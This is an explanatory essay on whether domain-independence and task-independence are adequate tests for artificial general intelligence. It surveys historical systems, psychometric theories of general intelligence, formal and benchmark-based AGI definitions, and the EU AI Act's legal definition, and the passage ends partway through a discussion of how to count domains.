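# Whether domain-independence and task-independence are the right tests for artificial general intelligence

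## What do the two tests ask of a machine?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine whose intelligence is general in the way people commonly take human intelligence to be. Engineers build its opposite, narrow AI, for one task or a small fixed set of tasks, such as playing chess or finding tumours in X-rays. Brookings' *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence* illustrates the contrast with a chess program that plays extraordinarily well but can't write an essay on the causes of the First World War.

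Two conditions lie behind most versions of this contrast.

- **Domain-independence:** the system's useful outputs extend beyond any one domain. A domain is a subject area or kind of environment, such as chess, radiology or household work, with its own facts and its own standard of a good answer.
- **Task-independence:** people can put the system's abilities to new tasks without redesigning or retraining it for each. A task is a specified job with an input, a required result and a way to judge success, and one domain contains many of them.

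This pair of tests is a reconstruction of a widespread view. No single text states the pair in these words, and different authors hold different parts of the view. Each test can also be read in two ways, and writers on AGI often switch between them without saying so.

### Subjects and forms, doing and learning

"Outputs in any domain" can mean outputs about any subject, such as law, cookery or thermodynamics. It can also mean outputs of any form, such as text, pictures and the movements of a robot arm. The difference matters most for chatbots, products that let people converse with a large language model (a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text). Using "domain" in the sense of subject, Prudkov (2025), in *On the construction of artificial general intelligence*, allows that one may argue that chatbots are not limited to a specific domain, since they answer arbitrary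 questions, write code and compose essays, even though the models inside them process only discrete information.

Someone who takes domains to be forms rather than subjects would ask more of a machine. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed sending a machine into a random kitchen to make a cup of coffee. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) takes his proposal as a reminder that language alone is not enough. The paper also faults defining AGI by "cognitive" tasks, because this seems to leave out physical tasks like locomotion. Two people could agree on every fact about a chatbot and still disagree about whether it passes the domain test, if one means subjects and the other means forms.

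The task test splits differently, since a system might already do many tasks or might be able to take up tasks that nobody prepared it for. Goldfeder and colleagues make this the main axis of their map of AGI definitions, which runs from AI that can do tasks out of the box to AI that can learn to do them. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, draws nearly the same line between "coverage", handling a wide variety of tasks, and "autonomy of adaptation", the ability to adjust to a new task without a human redesigning, retuning or rebuilding the system. Kriuk thinks that scale has given today's large models abundant coverage but only partial autonomy of adaptation.

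A machine can perform many tasks without being generally intelligent. *Replicating cognitive self-sufficiency to realize computational self-sufficiency in Artificial General Intelligence models*, a philosophy thesis (Kyambadde, 2023), gives a good example in the author's own computer. It performs as many tasks as it has programs installed, and its owner can always install more. Nobody would call it generally intelligent, because for each task somebody else solved the problem, wrote the solution as code and loaded it. Kyambadde concludes that the generality worth wanting is competence that a system acquires for itself.

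The example seems to defeat any test that merely counts tasks, but coverage is still some evidence. If a system handles ten thousand tasks and nobody wrote the solutions by hand, it probably has some ability that will apply to the next task too. The number of tasks can't establish how far that ability extends.

Some scales of generality are nevertheless based on coverage of tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, grades AI agents by the tasks they have mastered. One level requires a closely related set with a common structure, such as board games; the next requires several domains that draw on different abilities, such as linguistic, logical and creative ones; the top levels require most, and then all, of the domains in which humans do cognitive work. In principle, a system could move up these levels without learning anything after its release. Goldfeder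 and colleagues object to this approach on practical grounds. They argue that it requires an ever-growing list of benchmarks, whereas learning can be evaluated by measuring how quickly a system adapts to a new task.

### The redesign criterion

In *Artificial Superintelligence* (2015), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, calls a system domain-specific if nobody can switch it to a different domain without redesigning it. This rule doesn't require counting the domains a system can handle. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, cannot sort mail, and Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, cannot drive a car. An average person can work as a cook, a driver or a babysitter without being redesigned. The person may need some teaching but learns efficiently, perhaps just by watching, whereas Deep Blue would not learn to sort mail however many times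 someone demonstrated it.

Yampolskiy words the rule in terms of domains, but it is the learning version of the task test applied across domains. The system's current abilities matter little. The evaluator changes the job and looks at what kind of work people then have to do.

What the two tests require depends on where teaching a machine ends and redesigning it begins, and the literature draws that line in several places. Ben Goertzel's *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) treats the need for human "reprogramming or reconfiguration" as the mark of narrow AI, which typically needs it after even a small change of context. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) is stricter, requiring an AGI to solve distinct problems in different fields without retraining for each. It therefore classes both AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi, as narrow. AlphaZero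 played more than five million games against itself to reach its standard, which the paper contrasts with a system that learns chess and then applies its expertise to shogi.

Kriuk is stricter still, arguing that a person who words a prompt or chooses which documents a model should consult is still specifying the system by hand, so the human "has been moved, not removed." Kriuk also wants a system to change its own structure to suit the problem, and complains that a neural network with 70 billion parameters remains a neural network even when a simple decision tree would work better.

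This last standard looks too demanding for the purpose. An apprentice cook also depends on a teacher to choose the exercises and explain them well, and we do not say that the teacher has redesigned the apprentice. A more workable distinction, which also fits Yampolskiy's examples, is between what a system picks up through its ordinary inputs (instruction, demonstration, practice) and what requires an engineer to alter the system itself. Retraining is hard to classify under this distinction, because an engineer who gathers new data and runs a new training session has rewritten no code but has done much more than show the system how to do the job.

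### Four systems, two tests

In practice, some systems pass one test and fail the other. The table uses the subject reading of the domain test, and its only criterion for the task test is whether someone must rewrite the system before it can take up another task.

| | One kind of domain | Many domains |
|---|---|---|
| **One task** | A mammogram reader, which looks for signs of cancer in breast X-rays | A translation program, which turns text on any subject into another language |
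| **Many tasks** | A learner of many board and video games | A person, at first sight |

The mammogram reader fails both tests, which it was never designed to pass. The translation program can handle any subject people write about, whether in a contract, a love letter or a paper on fluid dynamics, but it fails the task test because it only translates. If someone asks it whether the contract is fair, it translates the question. On the form reading, it would also fail the domain test, because it produces only text.

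Dedicated programs of this kind once seemed the natural way to build AI. In *Book Review* (2019), on Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, Scott Alexander observed that Google Translate and AlphaGo were two different AIs and saw no reason for anyone to write one that did both jobs. A single chatbot can now translate and do many other jobs.

The game learner is the reverse case, with many tasks in one domain. Chess, Go and a shooting game are different tasks because they have different rules and winning strategies, and a program such as MuZero learned dozens of games without being told the rules. But all of them are games, with a score or a winner and a small closed world. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and machine learning, says researchers took to games because the rules limit a game's scope, which makes it a better first object of study than the full complexity of reality.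 The game learner's place in the table also depends on whether retraining is allowed. If needing new training for each game counts against the program, as it would under *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, it moves to the upper row beside the mammogram reader.

At first sight, a person passes both tests, as Yampolskiy's examples of cooking, driving and babysitting suggest. Yampolskiy no longer accepts this, and argues in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* that humans are not general intelligences. Goldfeder and colleagues agree.

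Success on one test is therefore poor evidence of success on the other. A system that can talk about anything may be able to do only a few things, and one that has learned fifty games may not be able to do anything outside games.

### From the General Problem Solver to "narrow AI"

The worry that a program might be too closely tied to its subject is about as old as AI research. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wrote that a program, taken as a theory of behaviour, is "highly specific", describing one organism in one class of situations, and that it must be modified when either changes. Their Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in symbolic logic, relied on rules of thumb closely tied to logic.

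The General Problem Solver, or GPS, was their attempt to loosen that tie. They presented it in Paris in June 1959, and the magazine Computers and Automation (1959) printed the paper. GPS works on any problem that a person can describe using objects and operators, which turn one object into another. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves; in logic, they are expressions and rules of inference.

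The program then applies what Newell, Shaw and Simon called means-ends analysis. It compares the current object with the goal object, picks out the most important difference, and tries to apply an operator that reduces it. If the operator does not fit the current object, making it fit becomes a subgoal, and the program applies the same procedure to that subgoal. Their everyday example is a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference between where the son is and where he should be is distance, which a car can reduce. The car needs a new battery to start, a repair shop has batteries, and the parent can reach the shop by telephone.

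None of this is specific to logic or chess. GPS was "general" only in the sense that its problem-solving methods were separate from the subject matter, so the same methods could be used on different subjects. People still had to supply the subject matter for each new domain. For symbolic logic, they gave GPS a definition of the objects, twelve operators, six kinds of difference, a table of which operators affect which differences, and a ranking of the differences by importance. Newell, Shaw and Simon thought it would not be hard to write a program that let GPS work out the table for itself, but the rest was left to people.

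GPS gets a mixed result on the redesign criterion. Its core stays the same across domains, but someone must first describe each domain in its terms. *Machine Cognition Models* (2012) reports that GPS worked mainly in logic, chess and puzzles in which letters stand for digits. All three have precise rules, so describing them is feasible, but mail sorting would have been harder to describe.

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, discussed the problem of generality in his 1971 Turing Award lecture but could not get it into satisfactory written form. He tried again in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1987), published sixteen years later, and judged the problem "almost as unsolved as ever". The first symptom on his list anticipates the redesign criterion: a small addition to the idea of a program often means a complete rewrite, beginning with the data structures.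 McCarthy credited GPS as the first system to separate the structure of goals and subgoals from the particular domain. He thought it still failed as a general problem solver because problems do not generally consist of turning one expression into another, and most of the knowledge people use to solve them does not fit into rules for doing so.

McCarthy's own remedy, which he had wanted since the late 1950s, was for programs to hold facts in a form that does not depend on how anyone will later use them. For example, a program could use the fact that two objects make a noise when they collide to make a noise, to avoid making one, to explain a noise, or to explain a silence (the brakes squealed but there was no crash, so the cars must have missed each other). This essay therefore already contains something close to both tests, as two separate engineering aims: methods that do not depend on the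 domain, which McCarthy associated with Newell and Simon, and facts that do not depend on the task.

The second aim proved as hard as the first. McCarthy wanted a database of common sense that any program could consult, but he found that every general statement had exceptions. Birds can fly, for example, but penguins, dead birds and birds with their feet in concrete cannot. New forms of logic could handle such exceptions, but researchers still could not build the database.

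Other researchers had meanwhile chosen to be less ambitious. Hector Geffner's *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (2018) recounts that early programs tended to fail on cases their programmers had not foreseen. Some builders responded by narrowing the domain until they could write down all the relevant knowledge, and the resulting programs were called expert systems. One of them, MYCIN, had many rules for inferring which bacterium was causing an illness, but, as McCarthy pointed out, it could not express the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow inside the body. Geffner describes a further shift in the 1980s from programs for ill-defined problems to algorithms for well-defined mathematical ones. Those algorithms are general in the sense that each applies to a whole class of mathematical models.

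According to Prudkov, decades of work on chess produced programs that beat any human player but have no use outside chess. Chess had seemed a promising start because people regarded it as a summit of human intelligence, and it was reasonable to expect that the principles behind a strong chess program would apply to other tasks. Kyambadde doubts that the founders of the field could have foreseen that such programs would remain so specialised, and treats the split between narrow and general intelligence as something researchers discovered along the way.

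By the early 2000s, narrow and general AI had separate names. The preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, a collection that Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin edited, contrasts "narrow AI" programs for playing chess, diagnosing diseases and driving cars with systems that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts and learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were built. This description includes both of this section's conditions, breadth of context and the ability to take up new problems. The preface also requires self-understanding and self-control.

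*Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), co-written by one of the people who coined the term AGI, argues that the field went wrong during its years of work on narrow AI by relying on the programmer's ingenuity. Most of the intelligence applied to each problem was therefore outside the machine. This criticism fits MYCIN better than AlphaZero, which learned how to play on its own. But it explains why needing a redesign should count against a system. If engineers had to rebuild Deep Blue before it could sort mail, they would be the ones supplying the understanding of mail.

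## What do the standard definitions of general intelligence require?

Psychologists were arguing over whether people have a general intelligence well before anyone tried to build a machine with one. The argument started from the finding that people who score above average on one mental test tend to score above average on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. The word "general" in definitions of AGI comes from that argument, and some of the newest definitions also use the tests.

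### One ability or many?

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolboys' standing in classics, French, English and mathematics with their musical talent and their ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart. He measured each link with a correlation, which is 0 when one score doesn't help predict the other and 1 when the two rise and fall exactly together. At one preparatory school, skill at telling tones apart correlated most strongly with classics (0.66) and French (0.65), less with English (0.54) and least with mathematics (0.45). The correlations with musical talent followed almost the same order.

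Spearman's explanation was that every test depends to some degree on one common ability, and on something specific to that test. Psychologists call this ability the general factor, or *g*. It follows that if classics depends on *g* twice as heavily as drawing does, any other test should correlate twice as strongly with classics as with drawing. Spearman found tables of correlations that came close to this pattern, and he thought only a general factor could produce it.

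Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to show that test scores can pass Spearman's check for a general factor when there isn't one. The total of a throw stood for a pupil's score on a test, and dice that counted towards more than one test stood for shared mental skills. If someone throws a set of dice and then rethrows half of them, for example, the two totals correlate at one half, because half the dice count towards both. Thomson set up ten imaginary tests, with 145 dice for each imaginary pupil. Of these, 109 counted towards only one test, and the other 36 counted towards several, but never more than five. Thomson and some students threw 5,220 dice to produce marks for a class of 36, and Thomson then ran Spearman's check on the results. A value of about 1 was supposed to indicate a general factor. The dice averaged 1.04, and 1.01 on a stricter version of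 the check, although no die counted towards all ten tests.

Thomson's dice showed only that the correlations were consistent with either one general ability or many overlapping ones, and Thomson didn't conclude that general ability was a fiction. In later decades Thomson developed a full rival theory, in which each test draws a sample from a large pool of small mental elements, or "bonds". Tredoux (2025) objects in *A Gaggle of g's* that if any bond can help with any test, each bond is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson had divided the general factor without eliminating it. This seems right about the later theory, but it doesn't apply to the original dice, none of which served more than half the tests.

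*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that the general factor, *g*, usually accounts for 40–60% of the variation in intelligence test scores, but researchers still disagree about whether *g* causes people's scores or only summarises them. Two groups revived Thomson's approach in 2009 and 2016. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes it as "not easily dismissed", though most intelligence researchers ignore it.

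Most major intelligence tests that psychologists give one-on-one now follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which sorts abilities into three layers. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* gives the usual outline, with the general factor at the top. The middle layer has about eight broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning, working memory, visual processing and processing speed. The bottom layer has more than 80 narrow abilities, such as deduction or vocabulary.

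The three psychologists for whom the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model is named never agreed about its top layer, the general factor *g*. McGrew (2023) reports in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* that the test developer Richard Woodcock negotiated the joint label in 1999 for practical reasons, while several overlapping teams were writing new tests. John Horn thought *g* was a statistical abstraction that matched nothing in the brain. John Carroll thought it might reflect something biological that affects how quickly and efficiently people process information, but admitted in print that it might be a "mathematical artifact". Raymond Cattell preferred several general capacities to one. McGrew, who worked with both Horn and Carroll, now recommends speaking of CHC theories in the plural.

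The general factor, *g*, describes how people differ from one another, so nobody can calculate it from a single machine's scores. A person's score on a short test helps predict their scores on other tests because people's scores on different tests correlate. Machines' abilities may not correlate in the same way. Deep Blue's skill at chess, for example, was no guide to what else it could do. A definition of AGI therefore can't simply use *g*. It has to specify how much breadth a machine needs, or describe generality in some other way.

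### Achieving goals in a wide range of environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for a definition that would apply equally to humans, dogs, robots and computer programs. They collected psychologists' definitions and found that these shared the idea of an individual who deals with an environment, pursues a goal, and adapts to situations that nobody could fully anticipate. They summarized this by saying that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

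They then turned this into mathematics. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but what earns reward differs between environments. In one example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. If they are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

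The measure adds up the agent's success over all such environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of environments the sum covers. It contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, provided the total reward on offer never exceeds 1.
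- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$. If $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, then $V_{\mu}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right)$, where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all the ways the interaction could go.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
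- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the Greek letter upsilon, is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

The term $2^{-K(\mu)}$ weights each environment, and each extra bit of program length halves the weight. An environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 10 bits has 1/1,024. Suppose these were the only two environments. A specialist that gets full reward in the complex one and nothing in the simple one scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A mediocre generalist that gets half the reward in the simple one and nothing in the complex one scores 1/16, or about 0.06, which is 64 times as much.

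Deep Blue scores low on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. It plays chess superbly, but a fairly long program is needed to describe chess, so chess has little weight in the score, and Deep Blue gets little reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very crude learner that records which actions have led to reward after which observations, picks the best one 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. The crude learner scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

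There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people who see the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but an intelligence test would mark 58 wrong. Legg and Hutter's weights likewise give higher average scores to agents that expect simple patterns. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Anyone who agrees with that objection still has to choose other weights, which may change the ranking of agents. Even with Legg and Hutter's weights, the scores depend on the programming language used to measure complexity, as *Ethical Artificial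 Intelligence* (2014) points out.

Legg and Hutter's formula also doesn't distinguish between domains and tasks. Each environment includes its own rewards, so chess with a reward for winning and chess with a reward for losing quickly are two different environments, although most people would call them two tasks in one domain. A high score therefore requires breadth across both domains and tasks.

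Legg and Hutter's definition also involves learning, because the agent isn't told which environment it is in. They discuss whether a young child, who learns fast but knows little, is as intelligent as an adult. They conclude that solving a hard problem immediately shows experience more than intelligence, while solving it eventually may show very little, since blindly trying a vast number of solutions might also succeed. They treat intelligence as adapting as quickly as the problem allows, which favors learning over coverage, in the terms of the previous section.

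Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. Legg and Hutter offer $\Upsilon$ as a definition rather than a practical test. It also doesn't use human performance as a standard. They wanted an absolute scale, so they rejected IQ-style scoring for machines, because an IQ compares a person with other people. They were not sure that humans would score especially well on $\Upsilon$, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input.

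### Who coined "AGI", and what did they mean?

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to two independent origins. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper on military technologies to mean AI systems that match or exceed the human brain "in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who didn't know of Gubrud's paper, suggested the same term in 2001 as the title of a collection that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were preparing, which came out in 2007.

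Gubrud's definition covers both what the machine can do and what it is like inside. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind proposal for grading AI systems, see no need for the comparison with the brain, since today's language models perform well even though they learn quite differently from humans. They hold that a definition of AGI should concern capabilities, whatever process produces them, which also removes any requirement that the machine be conscious.

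Goertzel and Pennachin's definition, described in the previous section, required breadth, learning and "autonomous self-control" but not human-level performance. But Goertzel's later remarks, reproduced in Marcus's *AGI versus "broad, shallow intelligence"*, suggest that humans were the reference point all along. Goertzel wrote that the people who brought the term "AGI" into use meant that a machine should have both knowledge and capability about as general as a typical human's and a human-like ability to generalise from experience to very different situations.

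A system could have typical human breadth because its training included examples of nearly everything people commonly do. On Goertzel's account, it would still not be an AGI if it failed in a situation unlike any in its training. Murray Shanahan's definition, which Morris and colleagues quote from a 2015 book, similarly requires that an AGI not be specialised for particular jobs and be able to learn as wide a variety of them as a person can. Of the definitions here, it comes closest to stating task-independence.

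### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, made learning the whole of the definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks. The argument starts from the fact that a developer can buy skill. With enough hand-written rules or enough training data, a machine can reach almost any standard at a fixed task, so the standard it reaches doesn't show how intelligent it is. A fair comparison has to take account of three things:

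- the knowledge that the system had built into it before it began;
- the amount of practice it got;
- how far the situations in which it has to perform differ from the ones in which it practised.

Chollet considered one system more intelligent than another with the same skill if it started with less built-in knowledge, practised less, or had to generalise further. By this standard, AlphaZero learns inefficiently despite playing superbly, because it needed millions of practice games. Chollet also thought that intelligence only makes sense relative to some range of tasks, and proposed comparing machines with humans over the range that humans can handle. Legg and Hutter's definition instead sums performance over every computable environment.

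Chollet later offered a rougher criterion for everyday use, which Marcus also quotes. It says we have AGI once it's no longer easy to think of problems that ordinary people can solve without training and AI models can't. Legg replied that he had been saying the same at DeepMind for at least ten years, except that he would restrict it to cognitive problems. The criterion is attractive because it needs no fixed list of tasks, since testers can keep inventing new ones. But the result depends on how inventive they are.

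### Human performance as the yardstick

Legg co-wrote the 2007 paper and the 2023 and 2026 DeepMind proposals. The 2007 paper uses an absolute scale, while both later proposals compare machines with people instead.

Morris and colleagues grade a system separately on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with humans, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. They call a system narrow if it handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, "including metacognitive tasks like learning new skills". They therefore treat the ability to learn as part of generality. They think physical skill makes a system more general, but they don't require it.

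Performance has five levels above "No AI". An Emerging system equals or slightly beats an unskilled human. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th, and an Exceptional system the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone. A Competent AGI must reach the Competent level on most cognitive tasks, and Morris and colleagues think this level best fits most earlier ideas of AGI.

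Separating performance from generality avoids confusing the two. Deep Blue is rated Exceptional and AlphaZero Superhuman, but both are narrow. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT as an Emerging AGI because it could attempt many tasks but did most of them no better than an unskilled person. People who disagree about whether such a system is an AGI may disagree only about which level deserves the name. The computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGIs, because they consider generality the essential property. Morris and colleagues reply that generality has to come with performance, so a model that can write code but often gets it wrong isn't yet usefully general.

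OpenAI's 2018 charter requires higher performance, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues like that economic value can be measured, but they see two problems. Some abilities that are part of intelligence, such as emotional understanding, may have no clear economic value. And a capable system produces economic value only if somebody uses it, which legal or ethical concerns might prevent.

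The charter also differs from the other definitions in that it doesn't mention learning. A system that could do most paid jobs better than people on the day of its release would qualify even if it never learned anything more. Such a system may be hard to build, since most jobs involve learning about a particular workplace, its customers and its habits. But learning would matter only because the work requires it, and a system that could do the work another way would also satisfy the charter.

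### Two lists of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its skills. The paper takes ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model in psychology and measures them by adapting the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people. Each ability contributes up to 10% of a total score, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

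"A Definition of AGI" scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Newer models have since overtaken both, so the scores no longer show what the best models can do.

| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
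| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The total more than doubled in two years, but both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as the ability to keep learning new information. Of the ten abilities, this is the closest to what the learning version of the task test is meant to measure. A model with full marks for the other nine and zero for memory storage would score 90% and appear close to success, so the individual scores are more informative than the total.

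Hendrycks and colleagues also chose to weight the ten abilities equally. They did so to give priority to breadth, and nothing in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model implies that speed matters exactly as much as reasoning. They avoid the old dispute over *g*, because adding up ten scores doesn't require a general factor behind them. They leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. They call the ten abilities "domains", which is yet another sense of the word, since the ten include a subject (mathematics), a form of input (auditory processing), and a capacity that a person needs in nearly every subject (working memory).

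Burnell and colleagues also list ten "faculties", but theirs are rather different. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text, movements or computer actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Unlike the earlier list, this one has a separate heading for learning but none for mathematics or reading, and speed is measured alongside the ten faculties instead of being one of them.

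The proposed procedure has three steps. Evaluators first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, using private questions so that the system can't have seen the answers in training. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty.

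The result is a profile of ten percentiles, so strength in one faculty can't make up for weakness in another. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that falls below the human median on even one faculty to struggle with at least some real-world tasks, and one that beats the median on all ten to do well in many real-world settings. Even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny, because no sample of people covers everything humans can do. The framework is still largely a plan. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests for attention, metacognition, social cognition and learning, so the faculty that matters most to the task test is among those evaluators are least ready to measure.

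These proposals also differ in whom they compare the machine with, so a system can be at "human level" under one and not under another. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its written English against that of people fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues use a broad sample of adults. Someone who has studied Finnish for a month reads it better than most adults in the world, but would rank near the bottom among people who know Finnish.

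### A legal definition without a human standard

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a "general-purpose AI model" rather than AGI, and uses the definition to decide which companies have duties under the Act. Such a model must display "significant generality", be able to competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and be able to form part of a variety of other systems or applications. For example, a bank's customer service program and a tutoring app might both run on the same model.

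Since "significant generality" is hard to apply, the European Commission published guidelines in July 2025 with a rule of thumb. A model probably counts if its developer used more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations to train it and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission uses the amount of computation as a stand-in for generality, assuming that very large models trained on very large amounts of data can usually do many things.

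The assumption sometimes fails, and the guidelines allow for this. Their examples of large models that fall outside the definition include ones trained only to transcribe speech, increase the resolution of images, play chess or video games, or model the weather. The speech transcriber produces text on whatever people talk about, from divorce to plumbing. Like the translation program in the previous section, it covers a very broad range of subjects but performs only one task. The Commission excludes it because its set of tasks is narrow, so under European law breadth of subject isn't enough to meet the definition.

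The legal standard is otherwise much lower than that of any AGI definition, so a general-purpose AI model in the legal sense may be far from an AGI. "Competently" need not mean as well as a person, and a model can qualify even if it learns nothing after its release.

### Where the definitions overlap

The table compares the definitions on five possible requirements. "Implied" means that the wording doesn't state the requirement but a system could hardly satisfy the definition without it.

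| Definition | Breadth of domains | Breadth of tasks | Learning new tasks | Human level of performance | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud (1997) | Yes | Yes | Implied: must acquire general knowledge | Yes | No |
| Legg and Hutter | Yes | Yes | Implied: the agent must discover what earns reward | No | No |
| Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in the original wording | Yes |
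| Shanahan (2015) | Implied | Yes | Yes | For breadth only | No |
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Implied | Yes | No | Yes, better than humans | Yes |
| Chollet (2019) | Implied | Yes | Yes, and efficiently | For range of tasks only | No |
| Morris and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Graded in levels | Graded separately |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, as part of the score | Yes | No |
| Burnell and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, as one faculty | Measured, with no single pass mark | No |
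| EU AI Act (2024) | Implied | Yes | No | No | No |

Every definition in the table requires breadth of tasks, and each either explicitly requires breadth of domains or is hard to meet without it. The two tests capture both requirements. On its learning reading, the task test also captures the ability to learn new tasks, which every definition except those in OpenAI's charter and the AI Act requires. On its coverage reading, the task test misses this ability, so a system could pass just by having enough skills at release.

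The tests drop the human standard of performance almost entirely. Domain-independence requires outputs to be useful, which rules out a machine that produces nonsense on every subject, but it doesn't specify how useful they must be. A system that gave mediocre legal, medical and cooking advice could pass both tests and still be at the Emerging level defined by Morris and colleagues. Marcus's own definition, which requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", would also exclude it.

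The two tests also omit autonomy, though fewer definitions require it. A system that acts only when instructed could pass both tests but might not be "highly autonomous" enough to meet the definition in OpenAI's charter.

Task-independence also omits Chollet's requirement of efficiency, though this is less obvious. It sets no limit on how much instruction or practice a system may need once it starts on a new task. Two systems could both learn bookkeeping without an engineer's help, one from a short manual and the other only after a hundred thousand worked examples. Both would pass the test, but Chollet would call the first far more intelligent, provided it hadn't started with more built-in knowledge of bookkeeping.

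## Can domains and tasks be defined well enough to measure independence from them?

Anyone who says that a system's abilities extend beyond one domain has to say where that domain ends and the next begins. Kyambadde illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary robot that can grind coffee beans and brew coffee from them. The robot passes the domain test if grinding and brewing are two domains, but it is about as narrow as a chess program if they are two steps in one job.

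Defining a domain by its own facts and its own standard of a good answer doesn't help much. By that definition, grinding and brewing coffee are separate domains, because grinding involves facts about particle size, brewing involves facts about water temperature, and a person can grind well and brew badly. But chess openings and endgames would also be separate domains, and hardly anyone would call a chess program general because it was good at both.

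### Counting domains

How people divide up work can change which of two systems looks more general. Suppose one robot only makes coffee, while another does the laundry and washes the dishes. If we count each household job as one task, the first robot does one task and the second does two. If we instead split coffee-making into grinding, brewing, frothing the milk and pouring, the first robot does four tasks and the second still does two.

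Published scores have the same weakness. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) includes a generality score in a method for judging how closely AI systems resemble human cognition. They apply it to Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained further on over ten million human decisions from psychology experiments. The score uses five domains: quantitative knowledge, reasoning, visual processing, language, and a combined category for the senses and movement. A system gets 1 for covering a domain, 0.5 for covering it partly and 0 otherwise. The combined category makes up half of the total because Da Pelo and colleagues consider the body central to human cognition.

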